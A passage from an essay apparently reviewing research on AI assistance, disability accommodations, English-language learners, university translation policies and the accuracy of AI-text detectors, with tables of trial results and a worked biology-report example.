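| Gain for classmates | Small | Large, unless they already write as well as the tool |
| Spread of essay marks | Still wide | Narrow |
| Agreement with the discussion marks | Rises, mainly for students with dyslexia | Falls for everyone |

The last row is the most informative. A student with dyslexia who understands serfdom well should do well in the discussion and badly in the unaided essay. A tool that removes the barrier brings the two marks closer together, but one that writes the essay gets students the same good mark whether or not they understand serfdom.

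Such an experiment would have to be large. Suppose the marks for two essays by the same student correlate at 0.6, and the differential boost is 0.24 standard deviations, the same as for extended time. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual level of significance, researchers would need about 220 students with dyslexia and 220 without. If the boost were only 0.13, the figure in Vanchu-Orosco's meta-analysis, they would need over 700 in each group. The Sheffield survey reached only 36 students with a specific learning difficulty, so several universities would have to run the experiment together.

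They would also need a group of students with ADHD, because those students mostly want help ordering their points. A result from students with dyslexia wouldn't show whether a chatbot's outline helps students with ADHD in the same way.

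## Whether AI help builds a skill or replaces it

AI help can distort a score, so that it no longer reflects what the student can do now. It can also keep the student from ever acquiring the skill, even if everyone reports the help openly. An experiment on history essays could show whether a chatbot's help distorts the marks, but not what a year of that help does to the student.

An accommodation can be valid in an exam and still be a poor way to learn. A physics exam score is still accurate if the student used a text reader, but a seven-year-old who has every text read aloud gets little practice in turning print into sounds. Conversely, a paragraph that a chatbot has rewritten doesn't show how well the student writes, but the student may learn something by comparing the two versions.

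### Trials of generative AI and later unaided work

Researchers test whether AI stops people learning by letting some people practise with it, then testing everyone without it. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in a journal in 2025) reports the best-known trial. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, it took place at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023, with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes and four 90-minute maths sessions. The students solved practice problems, then sat an exam without any help. Some classes practised with a chatbot much like ChatGPT, some with an AI tutor that gave hints and withheld answers, and the rest with only their notes and textbook.

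The open chatbot raised practice grades by 48% and the tutor raised them by 127%. In the exam, compared with students who had never had AI, those who had used the open chatbot scored 17% lower and those who had used the tutor scored about the same. The tutor's hints prevented the harm, but its practice gains did not lead to higher exam scores.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people recruited online, and found that independent performance dropped within about 15 minutes. In the second experiment, one group worked through 11 fraction problems with GPT-5 and then lost access to it without warning. That group solved 71% of the last three problems, compared with 77% for people who had worked alone. In the third experiment, on reading comprehension, the figures were 76% and 89%.

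Most of the group with GPT-5 said they had mainly asked it for answers, and they solved only 65% of the last fraction problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, nearly the same as people without AI. The participants chose how to use the chatbot, so those who asked for answers may have cared less, especially as their pay didn't depend on correct answers.

The trial by Contractor and Reyes points the other way. They gave 211 American undergraduates 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write a 500-word essay on it. On an unaided test straight afterwards, students who had been allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later the gap was 3.9 points, and the students who had been allowed AI also wrote somewhat better essays without it. Both later results fall just short of the usual threshold for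 statistical significance. Some students broke the rules on the first test, and leaving out those who admitted it roughly halves the immediate gain.

A rewriting tool produced the clearest benefit. In *Coach not crutch*, Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025) taught 2,238 people five principles of professional writing, then had some of them practise by rewriting a cover letter. Those who practised with a tool that instantly revised the letter typed about a quarter as much as those who practised alone, yet they then wrote better letters without the tool and were still ahead a day later. In a further experiment, people who only read a letter the tool had revised improved as much as those who had used it, so users probably learned from the example. Cover letters are short and formulaic, though, and a good example may be less helpful for learning how to order a historical argument.

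The longest study, *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026), is observational. It followed 26,811 pupils in one Chinese county for up to 30 months and compared those who started using generative AI with those who never did. Users' homework scores rose by 18% and their time on each assignment fell from 64 to 45 minutes, but their scores in monthly closed-book exams fell by 20% within six months. The losses were concentrated among the roughly 80% of users who finished their homework implausibly fast, while users who took as long as non-users scored about as well as them in exams. The method can't fully rule out that pupils who took up chatbots were already losing interest in school. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), an observational study of a commercial maths platform, also found less study time and less knowledge.

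The table puts the results on a common scale, in standard deviations:

| Study | Task done with AI | Effect on later unaided work |
|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, open chatbot | Maths practice | −0.19 in the same session |
| Bastani and colleagues, tutor with hints | Maths practice | −0.01 in the same session |
| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | Fractions | −0.20 within minutes |
| Liu and colleagues, third experiment | Reading comprehension | −0.42 within minutes |
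| Contractor and Reyes | Learning a topic and writing about it | +0.28 at once, +0.21 after a week |
| Lira and colleagues, compared with practising alone | Rewriting a cover letter | +0.38 at once, +0.41 after a day |
| Strömberg and colleagues | Homework | −1.4 within six months |

The Chinese figure is several times larger than the others. Strömberg and colleagues explain that averaging each pupil's marks over seven to nine subjects narrows the spread of marks, and that the effect would be about half as large on the usual scale. Even a loss of 0.7 would be remarkable, so some caution is warranted.

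### Why the results differ

In trials with students, access to AI doesn't generally harm learning. Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 trials that compared AI with no AI on an unaided test and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29). Results vary a good deal between trials. Pupils in Sierra Leone who had eight weeks of maths lessons with Google's Gemini gained 0.26 standard deviations, while students at the University of Nottingham who studied Esperanto with ChatGPT learned about as much as those without it.

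The quality of the model doesn't seem to explain the variation. The meta-analysis *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* reports no significant difference between studies that used ChatGPT-3.5 and those that used ChatGPT-4. Students in late 2026 have much stronger models, but a stronger model mainly makes it easier to hand over the whole task.

A better explanation is that the effect depends on whether the AI performed the skill that the researchers later tested. The Turkish students were learning to solve maths problems, and the open chatbot could solve those problems for them. Contractor and Reyes tested knowledge of a topic, and their students mostly asked the AI to explain it. Everyone had 35 minutes, so students who spent less time writing could spend more time reading. Students who had the AI write for them submitted essays that graders rated 1.5 standard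 deviations above those of students without AI. They had lost the whole advantage when they wrote unaided a week later. This group was small and self-selected.

Six trials avoid self-selection because the researchers steered people towards different uses of the same tool, for instance by having it withhold answers. In four of them, the people steered towards doing more of the work themselves scored higher afterwards.

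None of this research tests a chatbot that turns notes into an outline, but the marks in Contractor and Reyes's trial give a hint. While students had AI, it improved the organisation of their essays (by 0.31 standard deviations) more than the other four qualities graded. In the unaided essays a week later, organisation showed the smallest gain of the five (0.15), which could easily be chance. Students may be able to organise an essay with AI without learning to do it themselves, but the estimates are too imprecise to settle it.

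### Text readers, spellcheckers and dictation

Older assistive tools raise the same worry, and the best evidence on reading is mildly reassuring. *Effects of assistive technology for students with reading and writing disabilities* (Svensson, Nordström and Lindeblad, 2021) studied 149 students with severe reading disabilities. One group had 24 sessions of training with assistive technology, and the other had the school's usual support. Over the following year, both groups improved as much as students in general, and neither improved more than the other.

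Svensson and colleagues conclude that the technology seems to carry over to reading ability. But the students with ordinary support kept pace too, so the comparison shows only that the technology didn't noticeably slow reading development, and a study of this size could miss a small harm or benefit. In an earlier pilot, *Assistive technology as reading interventions for children with reading impairments*, Lindeblad, Nilsson and colleagues (2017) gave reading apps to 35 pupils aged 10 to 12. Reading Rockets summarises the result as a possible gain in reading ability a year later. Mosito, Warnick and Esambe (2017), in *Enhancing reading abilities of learners with intellectual impairments through computer technology*, used text-to-speech stories at a special school in Cape Town but did not claim that the stories improved reading.

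Researchers know less about writing. Stockholm University's *Assistive technology for students with severe writing difficulties*, which introduces a project with pupils aged 10 to 12, notes that research on assistive technology for producing text is limited. It is therefore largely unknown whether years of spelling correction, word prediction or dictation weaken a dyslexic pupil's unaided writing. The effect may well differ between tools. A spellchecker shows the correct word next to the student's attempt, as the rewriting tool did with whole letters, whereas dictation removes spelling from the task.

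As of December 2026, no known controlled trial has tested how generative AI affects the later unaided work of students with disabilities. Lira and colleagues found that the benefit of their tool didn't depend on how well people wrote to begin with. That is encouraging for weak writers, but weak writing has many causes besides dyslexia. *Human–AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (Al-Refai, Colunga Reyes and colleagues, 2025) mentions a dyslexic student in the Swiss, French and German interviews who wondered how far anyone still needs to learn spelling when software corrects it.

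### Remediation or compensation

Special-education teachers distinguish between remediation, which is teaching the weak skill, and compensation, which is using a tool to get round it. Those who favour remediation think schools should teach basic skills for as long as a student can make progress, because later skills depend on them. Liu and colleagues make this argument about fractions, which pupils need to understand before they can learn algebra, even though a calculator can handle them. *Writing Instruction in the Age of AI* (2025), published by the teacher-training company Keys to Literacy, adds that students often have to write without AI, in school and outside it.

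Remediation can also work for children with dyslexia. *Stability in Reading Improvement After Home-Based Multi-Componential Training for Children* reports that they read texts faster and more accurately after training at home. At a later follow-up, they had kept their gains in single-word accuracy, but their gains in speed were less certain. They did not clearly improve at reading invented words, which a reader can only sound out.

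Defenders of compensation reply that some students will always need the tool, as some people always need a wheelchair, and that withholding it keeps them from learning higher skills. A dyslexic first-year who reads 100 words a minute needs 12 hours to read six set articles of 12,000 words each. If a term of training raised that speed by 10%, it would save about an hour. A text reader running at 250 words a minute, a typical speed for a student reading silently, would finish in under five hours, leaving the student about seven hours to think about the articles. The loss from withholding the tool may also build up over the years. Bolt and Thurlow suspect that some older pupils fall behind in maths because nobody read them the textbook.

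The wheelchair comparison is better than its critics allow, but it supports teaching the skill as well as compensating for it. A child with a spinal injury can have physiotherapy and use a wheelchair on a school trip, and the chair doesn't make the exercises pointless. Similarly, a child with dyslexia can have a reading lesson without a text reader and a science lesson with one. Svensson and colleagues' result suggests that training with the technology needn't come at the expense of reading. The two approaches compete only for time, since an hour spent on spelling can't be spent on history.

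Both sides also need to specify which tool they mean, because a summary removes some of the thinking that text-to-speech leaves to the student. Al-Refai and colleagues cite an experiment in which good comprehenders understood a text less accurately from an AI summary than from the original. Many dyslexic students understand well when they listen, so a summary could weaken the comprehension that text-to-speech is supposed to protect.

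### Age, prognosis and the purpose of the course

The case for remediation is strongest for young children, who have the most to gain from learning a skill and the most years to use it. A researcher named Meyer told The Hechinger Report that giving AI writing tools too early to very weak writers and young children could be "detrimental". By university, the case for accommodation is usually stronger, because a history department, for example, doesn't teach students to decode words. *Self-devised assistive techniques by university students with learning disabilities* describes assistive technology as a way around the heavy reading and writing that degrees demand.

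A student's prognosis is harder to judge than their age. Teaching a skill "as long as progress is possible" gives a school no stopping point, because some progress is nearly always possible. It makes more sense to ask how much the student gained from the last term of good teaching and what they missed to attend it. A student with a poor prognosis for one skill may still be able to learn the skill that replaces it. The Mississippi student who had recently lost their sight needed someone to read to them right away and also needed Braille lessons.

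The purpose of the course matters as much as either. One reasonable way to divide things up would be:

| Student | Where a tool makes sense | What to go on teaching without it |
|---|---|---|
| A seven-year-old who is behind in reading | Text reader in science | Turning print into sounds |
| A fifteen-year-old with severe dyslexia after years of good teaching | Text reader and spelling correction in most subjects | Reading and spelling the words the pupil needs most often, if the pupil wants to |
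| A first-year historian with dyslexia | Text reader, dictation and spelling correction throughout | Weighing sources and building an argument |
| A first-year historian with ADHD | Software that turns the student's own diagram into an outline | Deciding how the points connect |

The student with ADHD is the difficult case. At eighteen or nineteen, this student is old enough for tools that compensate for weak reading or spelling, but the degree is meant to teach students to order an argument, and most first-years are still bad at it. A student who has a chatbot do this in every essay may reach the final year without having practised it. But if the department simply forbids the chatbot, the student may hand in nothing and practise even less. A tutor could let the student draw the connections first and then compare them with the chatbot's outline. That resembles how people learned from the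 revised cover letters, though nobody has tested whether it works for outlines.

Exam rules can discourage schools from giving pupils useful practice without assistive tools. British exam boards tie the use of speech recognition and spellcheckers to how a candidate normally works at school, which stops schools from introducing a tool on exam day to raise marks. But a teacher who wants a dyslexic fourteen-year-old to write one unaided paragraph a week might worry that the exercise will weaken the pupil's claim to a spellchecker two years later. Schools could avoid this problem by recording which lessons use the tool and which deliberately leave it out, so that the unaided practice counts as part of the pupil's normal way of working.

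## Whether a language barrier should be treated like a disability

American law treats a language barrier as temporary, so a pupil who moves from Warsaw to Chicago at nine has different rights from a dyslexic classmate, who may need spelling correction for life. Testing specialists care less about the cause of a barrier, because a wordy physics question makes it hard to tell how much physics either pupil knows.

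### English learners in American schools

In *Lau v. Nichols* (1974), the US Supreme Court considered the case of about 1,800 Chinese-speaking pupils in San Francisco whose schools taught them in English without extra help in learning it. The Court held that providing the same teachers and textbooks was not equal treatment for pupils who couldn't understand the lessons. It relied on Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans discrimination by national origin in programmes that take federal money, and on federal guidelines that applied the ban to practices with a discriminatory effect.

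Later that year Congress passed the Equal Educational Opportunities Act, which requires school systems to take "appropriate action" to overcome language barriers. In *Castañeda v. Pickard* (1981), a federal appeals court interpreted this to mean that schools must base their language programmes on a sound educational theory, carry them out properly, and change them if pupils don't overcome the barrier. The right to help in tests comes mainly from a third law, the Every Student Succeeds Act of 2015, which requires states to include English learners in their tests and give them appropriate accommodations.

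These laws remain in force, but the federal government has withdrawn much of its advice on following them. Najarro (2025) reported in *Trump Admin. Quietly Rescinds Guidance on English Learners' Rights* that the Education Department had rescinded a 2015 letter telling schools how to meet their duties to more than 5 million English learners. The department told K-12 Dive that the letter did not fit the administration's priorities. Modan (2026) reported that in October 2026 the Education and Justice departments declared seven guidance documents, including some on English learners, "not enforceable". Modan also reported that the Education Department had closed its Office of English Language Acquisition.

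Craven (2025), of the education non-profit IDRA, stresses that *Lau* and Title VI still bind schools. But in July 2026 the U.S. Department of Education removed several provisions on discriminatory effects from its Title VI regulations, the kind of rules the Court had relied on in *Lau*. The 1974 Act now matters more because families can sue under it without the government's help and, under *Castañeda*, without proving that the school meant to discriminate.

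US and UK law give university students little right to language accommodations. The US Equal Educational Opportunities Act of 1974 covers state and local school systems. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act does cover universities, but it doesn't give students a general right to write in another language or have their English corrected. The UK's Equality Act prohibits discrimination by national origin, but it requires reasonable adjustments only for disability. An international student could argue that a language rule is indirect discrimination, but the university would probably answer that a course taught in English may require English.

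### One dictionary

British exam practice can be strict even for pupils at school. OxfordAQA's *Exam access arrangements and reasonable adjustments* (2026) covers international GCSEs and A levels, which schools across Europe, Africa and Asia offer, so many candidates presumably sit them in a second language. The only arrangement OxfordAQA allows because of a candidate's first language is a bilingual dictionary that gives only word-for-word translations. Schools can allow one without approval or evidence, but candidates can't use it in exams that test one of the dictionary's languages or a similar one.

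Disabled candidates can apply for extra time, a reader or a scribe. A candidate with a learning difficulty qualifies for a reader if their standardised reading score is 84 or less, roughly the lowest one in seven, unless the difficulty comes mainly from English being a second language. That exception is hard to apply because the score alone can't show the cause. A Spanish-speaking fifteen-year-old who scores 80 on an English reading test might have dyslexia, limited English, or both. Schools could look at how well the pupil reads in Spanish, if anyone there can judge it.

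OxfordAQA's rule makes sense if the qualification is partly meant to show that a pupil can study in English. It makes less sense in mathematics, where a pupil who misreads "at least" loses marks for a reason unrelated to algebra.

### Research on accommodations for English learners

American states used to treat English learners like pupils with disabilities, which put English learners at a disadvantage. *Are Accommodations for English Learners on State Accountability Assessments Evidence-Based?* (Rios, Ihlenfeldt and Chavez, 2020) cites an earlier review, which found that 64 of the 104 accommodations states offered English learners in 2006–07 were not designed for them. Sitting in a small group might calm an anxious pupil, but it doesn't help an English learner understand an unfamiliar word.

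Four meta-analyses have measured, in standard deviations, how much accommodations raise English learners' scores. The first two rows and the details for the third come from Rios and colleagues' summary. The average in the third row comes from Li and Suen's *The Effects of Test Accommodations for English Language Learners*.

| Meta-analysis | Studies | Average gain | Main findings on particular help or pupils |
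|---|---|---|---|
| Kieffer and colleagues (2009) | 11 | 0.04 | English dictionaries and glossaries gained 0.18; the other six kinds showed no clear benefit |
| Pennock-Roman and Rivera (2011) | 14 | Varied with the time limit | Pop-up English glossaries gained 0.29 under tight limits; English dictionaries and glossaries gained 0.23 with ample time |
| Li and Suen (2012) | 19 | 0.16 | Pupils with little English gained 0.57 |
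| Rios and colleagues (2020) | 26 | 0.16 | No single kind of help had a clear effect |

The average gain of 0.16 is about half the 0.30 that Vanchu-Orosco found for students with disabilities. Even the better results for particular kinds of help are fragile. Pennock-Roman and Rivera's two figures rest on two and three measured effects. *On the Effectiveness of Pop-Up English Language Glossary Accommodations for EL Students* (Cohen, Tracy and Cohen, 2017) reports a later randomised trial in which pop-up glossaries in state tests had inconsistent benefits for English learners.

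Rios and colleagues' results for each kind of help, before they adjusted for differences between studies, were:

| Help | Average gain | Measured effects |
|---|---|---|
| Translated or dual-language test | 0.09 | 24 |
| Simplified English | 0.05 | 27 |
| Dictionaries and glossaries | 0.15 | 25 |
| Two or more kinds together | 0.43 | 12 |
| Extra time | Too few to average | 3 |

The 0.43 estimate has a margin of error wide enough to include zero. Bilingual dictionaries account for only six of the 25 effects in the third row, although about 85% of the testing programmes allowed them in English tests. Extra time was just as common, but researchers had barely tested it. Researchers had studied simplified English most, but only one programme offered it in mathematics.

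Looking up words takes time, so the benefits of a dictionary and of extra time probably depend on each other. Pennock-Roman and Rivera's results suggest the same, since ordinary dictionaries worked best when time was plentiful and pop-up dictionaries, which are quicker to use, worked best when it was short. OxfordAQA allows second-language candidates a dictionary but no extra time.

Accommodations may also do little because many English learners haven't learned the subject well enough, a conclusion that TIE, a magazine for international schools, draws from Kieffer and colleagues' work. Bolt and Thurlow suspected the same of some older pupils with learning disabilities. A test translated into Spanish may even be harder for a Spanish-speaking pupil who arrived at six and learned all their mathematics in English.

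An international student at university is usually in the opposite position. Someone who studied biology in Spanish until eighteen knows the concepts and the Spanish words for them. Translation could help this student much more than it helps the average English learner in an American school, but the school studies don't show how much. Li and Suen's 0.57 is the most relevant figure, because it suggests that help matters most when language is the main obstacle.

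### From human proofreaders to AI

Universities argued about language help long before chatbots, because international students could pay a proofreader. A proofreader can mark a missing article and leave the rest of the sentence alone, but may have to decide what the student meant when rewriting a confused paragraph. Wealthier students could afford more of this help, and students with English-speaking parents could get it for free.

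The University of York's *Student guidance on using AI and translation tools* (2023) calls unauthorised or undisclosed help from people or software "false authorship" if it changes the work so much that the student is no longer its author. Students may translate a word or phrase, but submitting translated text of a sentence or more risks an accusation. Grammar tools may correct typing errors automatically, but should point out poor grammar without correcting it.

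Since July 2026, the University of Leeds' *Assistance with coursework for taught students* has allowed students to use generative AI and translation tools in coursework unless the assignment brief says otherwise. They may not pay a human proofreader, and friends may comment on the work but not edit it. Leeds may have fairness in mind, since a chatbot is far cheaper than a professional. Letting a chatbot edit the work but not a friend is still odd, because the friend would probably change less.

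Other universities have rules closer to York's. The University of Bristol's *Academic integrity* counts it as cheating to use AI or translation tools for more than an occasional short phrase and basic grammar and spelling checks, unless the assessment allows more. The University of Huddersfield's *Support with academic misconduct investigations* warns that translating large portions of one's own text may be misconduct, because it is unclear who wrote the English version. Tutors there can ask a student to summarise the content or explain the vocabulary.

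| University | Translating the student's own draft | Correcting the student's English |
|---|---|---|
| Leeds | Allowed by default | Software may do it; other people may only comment |
| York | Words and phrases only | Software may fix typing errors and point out poor grammar |
| Bristol | An occasional short phrase, by default | Basic checks |
| Huddersfield | Large portions may be misconduct | No university proofreading service |

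York also warns that consistently flawless grammar can suggest false authorship if the student can't write that way unaided. A second-language writer who checks their grammar carefully is therefore more likely to be suspected than a careless native speaker, and AI detectors can increase that risk. York asks students to keep their drafts, which are their best protection.

These rules cover something many students already do. Researchers at the University of Aberdeen had earlier found that more than half of international students routinely use translation software for written assignments, lectures and reading.

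### Should students be able to write in their own language?

Mundt and Groves argued in 2016 that if a university values the ideas in an essay most, a student should be able to write in their own language and let software translate. "The intellectual merit, then, would still be the student's", they wrote, in a passage quoted in *The Challenges and Possibilities of Machine Translation for Transnational Higher Education*, a presentation on teaching abroad. They compared translation with asking a friend or paying a stranger to proofread.

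They also made an argument from fairness, which Slator's *Machine Translation Use in Higher Education* summarises. Outside language classes, translation software could let universities assess every student "solely on content". A student who can explain natural selection precisely in Spanish may write three plain sentences about it in English and leave out the qualification that makes the explanation correct. The marker then concludes that the student doesn't understand the qualification, and gives them a lower mark in biology than an equally good classmate who is a native English speaker.

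Mundt and Groves set the condition that the content must not suffer much in translation. This was a serious restriction in 2016. Current AI models translate a Spanish biology report fluently, so the more likely problem now is that the English reads better and more confidently than the original.

Opponents answer that the student enrolled in a degree taught in English. At a Melbourne conference in 2023, Helen Gniel of Australia's higher education regulator said machine translation needed to be debated, according to Times Higher Education's *Student use of machine translation ‘a debate we have to have’* (2023). She accepted that graduates would write in their first language at work, then translate and polish the text. But she thought doing this during the degree was a problem because students are expected to be educated in English. An employer may assume that a graduate of an English-language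 university can write an email in English without help.

In England this expectation is also a rule. The Office for Students' *Securing student success*, the framework for regulating universities, requires them to assess "technical proficiency in the English language" in a way that suits the level and content of the course. Bristol cites such a requirement when it tells students that it must assess their English to award degrees. The rule has two exceptions, one for courses that assess another language and one for cases where equality law requires the university to make an exception. The regulator gives dyslexia as an example of the second and expects such cases to be rare.

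The rule also affects the dyslexic history student, because a department that ignores spelling for everyone may have to explain to the regulator how it assesses English. Still, the rule only partly supports Gniel's side. The regulator's definition of a "course" includes a single module, so a university can't safely leave all its English assessment to one compulsory essay. But the regulator doesn't set what share of the marks must be for English, and a way of assessing it that suits a laboratory report may not suit a literature dissertation. A university can therefore assess English and still give most of a biology mark for biology.

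Opponents also worry that students who translate everything will stop improving. The little evidence available isn't alarming. Lee and Kang (2024), in *Effects of machine translation on L2 writing proficiency*, studied Korean middle-school pupils who wrote in English with and without machine translation. Their scores dropped when they lost the software, more in grammar than in vocabulary, but stayed above their starting level. Ordinary lessons could explain some of that improvement. *The effects of machine translation (MT) use on the writing quality* (2026) followed 130 Korean university students, who wrote unaided at the start and end of an English course and used translation four times in between. The effect on their unaided writing depended on how good their English already was. Neither study covers students who translate every assignment for three years, the case that most worries universities.

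A student who drafts in English and has AI polish the sentences has at least chosen the English words, and gets practice from comparing the two versions. But polishing can help almost everyone in the class, including native speakers who write badly, so it is harder than translation to justify as help for international students in particular. Translating from Spanish doesn't help a student who speaks only English, so it would pass a strict test that other students gain nothing. However, it would also pass that test in an English exam, where it does the whole task.

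### A biology report drafted in Spanish

Suppose a second-year student from Colombia at an English university measures how temperature affects catalase, an enzyme that breaks down hydrogen peroxide. The student designs the experiment, collects the data, writes a 1,500-word report in Spanish and has an AI model translate it. The student knows enough English to read the translation, but not to write that well.

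The report assesses biology, and the student finished the design, graphs and explanation before using the translation software, so the translation doesn't supply the skill being tested. The student still has to check the English. If the Spanish draft said that activity fell above 45 °C "posiblemente" (possibly) because the enzyme lost its shape, and the translation omits that word, the English version overstates what the data support. A marker might deduct marks for the overstatement or reward the confidence. The student should keep the Spanish draft so that anyone who doubts the report can compare the two.

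The department could meet its duty to assess English by giving it ten of the hundred marks. Students who declare a full translation would lose those ten but could still earn the other ninety. British exam boards do something similar with spellcheckers and spelling marks. A student who would have earned four of the ten unaided would lose four marks by using a translation, but may gain more than that elsewhere because the marker can now follow the biology.

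The report assesses scientific writing in English, so the translation replaces much of the assessed work, namely choosing the right tense for the methods and stating uncertainty the way English-speaking biologists do. But the student decided in Spanish what belonged in the results and what in the discussion, which is part of scientific writing in any language. A marker with separate criteria could give marks for the structure but not the prose. It would be better to let the student plan in Spanish and write in English with a dictionary, because the student would then write the assessed sentences.

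If the report is an assignment for an English course, AI translation substitutes for the skill being assessed, however good the science is. The English department at the Prague University of Economics and Business bans using AI to create any assignment unless the teacher or university authorises it, according to the university's *Using AI in assessed assignments*. That is reasonable for marked work. In ungraded practice, comparing one's own English with a translation could be a good exercise, and York lists it among the acceptable uses.

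| Help | Biology | Scientific writing in English | English course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilingual dictionary | Legitimate | Legitimate | Substitution where vocabulary earns marks |
| Correcting grammar in the student's English | Legitimate, apart from any marks for English | Substitution for the grammar marks | Substitution where grammar earns marks |
| Translating the whole Spanish draft | Legitimate if every claim survives, apart from any marks for English | Substitution for the prose | Substitution |
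| Translating an English article into Spanish for background | Legitimate | Legitimate unless the course assesses reading | Substitution if the course assesses reading |

University rules on translation don't always depend on what an assessment is meant to measure. At Bristol, the translated report would count as cheating unless the instructions allowed it, even if the department cared only about biology. At Leeds, it would be allowed unless the brief forbade it, even if the department cared a great deal about English. Either default can work, but only if lecturers remember to override it when necessary. If they forget, the Leeds default is better for international students, while Bristol's better protects the validity of marks for English. American law schools that ban translation of students' own writing have at least decided that English is part of what they teach.

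If the student also has dyslexia, the university must consider adjustments for it, such as spelling correction, but has no such duty to consider a translation. A classmate from Madrid without dyslexia, whose English is equally awkward, can't ask for either. This difference is legally defensible because dyslexia is lasting and the classmate's English should improve, but it is harder to defend as measurement because the awkward English hides both students' knowledge of biology to the same extent.

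If the report is meant to test biology, the simplest remedy is to let the whole class use AI to translate. Exams are harder, because a chatbot allowed for translation could also answer the questions. For exams, the university could follow American schools in treating help for a language barrier as temporary. First-year students who were taught in another language could have a bilingual dictionary and 25% more time, and lose both by the final year, when the university expects their English to have caught up.

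## Whether permitted help can be told from substitution

A rule that lets a chatbot translate or reword an essay, but not supply its argument, works only if the lecturer can tell which it did. The finished essay can easily mislead the lecturer. Suppose a dyslexic student dictates a complete argument about serfdom and, as their disability letter allows, has a chatbot reword it. A classmate asks a chatbot why serfdom declined and writes up the answer in their own words. The first essay is full of the chatbot's phrasing and the second has none, although only the first student worked out their own argument.

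The kinds of help in the middle of the list of eight are the source of most of the difficulty in telling permitted help from substitution. A summary or an outline affects which points the student makes and in what order, but not the wording if the student writes the sentences. Translation and rewriting change every sentence but may leave the argument intact. A biology report translated from a student's Spanish draft, a draft reworded by AI and an essay that a chatbot invented can all read alike, because a language model chose the words in each. Texts that mix human and AI writing are even harder to judge. According to *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), detectors do badly when human and AI sentences alternate or when a person has edited the AI's sentences.

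### How accurate detectors are

An AI detector is a program that estimates from the wording whether AI produced a text. Liang and colleagues (2023) ran seven detectors on essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. Garland (2026) reports in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* that the detectors wrongly attributed 61.3% of the essays to AI, and one flagged nearly 98%. The detectors rarely made this mistake with native speakers' writing. Many detectors look for predictable wording, and people writing in a second language often stick to common words and patterns.

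The leading commercial detectors now do far better. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) tested two of them, GPTZero and Pangram, on essays from applicants to an American master's programme between 2020 and 2022, when hardly anyone could have used a chatbot. GPTZero wrongly labelled 0.1% to 0.3% of the essays as AI-written, depending on the year, and Pangram at most 0.1%. Each applicant submitted about five essays, so the chance that an applicant had at least one essay falsely flagged was higher, at 0.8% with GPTZero and 0.3% with Pangram. Isley and colleagues found no sign that international applicants, or those who had taken an English test, were falsely flagged more often than others.

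In two smaller tests, neither program flagged any text. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, ran both programs on 306 research abstracts from 2013–15, and *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports a test on 200 texts from before 2022. Samples of this size can't rule out true error rates of about 1% and 1.5% respectively, but Liang and colleagues' result no longer describes the best detectors.

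Some AI detectors may still wrongly flag work by non-native writers. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) tested 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts by non-native writers, before and after correction by a human editor. On unedited manuscripts from before ChatGPT, false positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%, and four detectors flagged nearly everything. Human editing lowered one detector's rate from 16.7% to 7.6% and raised another's from 25.2% to 31.6%. Jeong works for the editing firm that supplied the manuscripts. A lecturer who uses the first free detector they find could get a good one or one that flags nearly everything.

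*Testing of Detection Tools for AI-Generated Text* (2023) found that six of 14 tools wrongly flagged human writing as AI-generated, and that the risk was much higher for human-written texts that had been machine-translated. None of the 2026 tests repeated this with current detectors.

There is very little evidence on disabled students. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, compared about 60,000 Reddit posts from forums for autistic people and general forums. A detector flagged 1.9% of the posts from autism forums as AI-generated and 1.5% of those from general forums. When they cut longer posts to exactly 300 words, the rates were 1.7% and 1.2%, or one extra false flag per 200 posts. But the detector dates from 2019, the posts aren't essays, and nobody verified which writers were autistic. As of December 2026, no known study has measured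 how often a current detector wrongly flags students with dyslexia, ADHD or anxiety.

A university could fill this gap fairly cheaply by running its detector on essays that students handed in before ChatGPT and comparing the false positive rates for students with and without a registered disability. Garland proposes an audit of this kind. The university would need to protect the students' privacy, since the essays would go to an outside company.

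### When a chatbot has reworded the text

Detectors are much less useful for judging permitted help. Karr and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash rewrite each abstract to improve the prose, and also had it write new abstracts from the full articles. Pangram flagged 97% of the new abstracts and 64% to 80% of the reworded ones. GPTZero flagged about 85% of the new abstracts and 38% to 49% of the reworded ones. The flagged abstracts did contain a model's wording, but a marker can't tell from the score who decided what an abstract says.

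The instructions asked for general improvement, not just grammar correction, so a student who uses AI only to fix spelling probably runs a smaller risk of being flagged. Karr and colleagues then put the AI texts through a "humaniser", a program that rewrites text to evade detectors, and the two detectors caught 4% or fewer of them. A student can therefore hide substitution more easily than an honest student can avoid being flagged for rewording.

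Some detectors also have a "mixed" label for texts that combine human and AI writing. Isley and colleagues found that counting "mixed" as AI use raised Pangram's false positive rate from at most 0.1% of essays to between 1.4% and 2.8%. A department that uses this label to catch partial help will therefore accuse more students who had no AI help.

Garland argues that no detector that sees only a single finished text can avoid this trade-off. Some students naturally write much as a chatbot does, and a detector that catches most AI text must also catch some of theirs:

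Average false positive rate ≥ *p* × (*c* − *d*)

Here *p* is the share of students whose writing is close to AI text, *c* is the share of AI text that the detector catches, and *d* is how far those students' writing is from AI text, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). If 10% of students have writing within 0.05 of AI text and the detector catches 80% of AI text, the false positive rate is at least 0.10 × (0.80 − 0.05), or 7.5%. At a university with 10,000 students, that is at least 750 false accusations.

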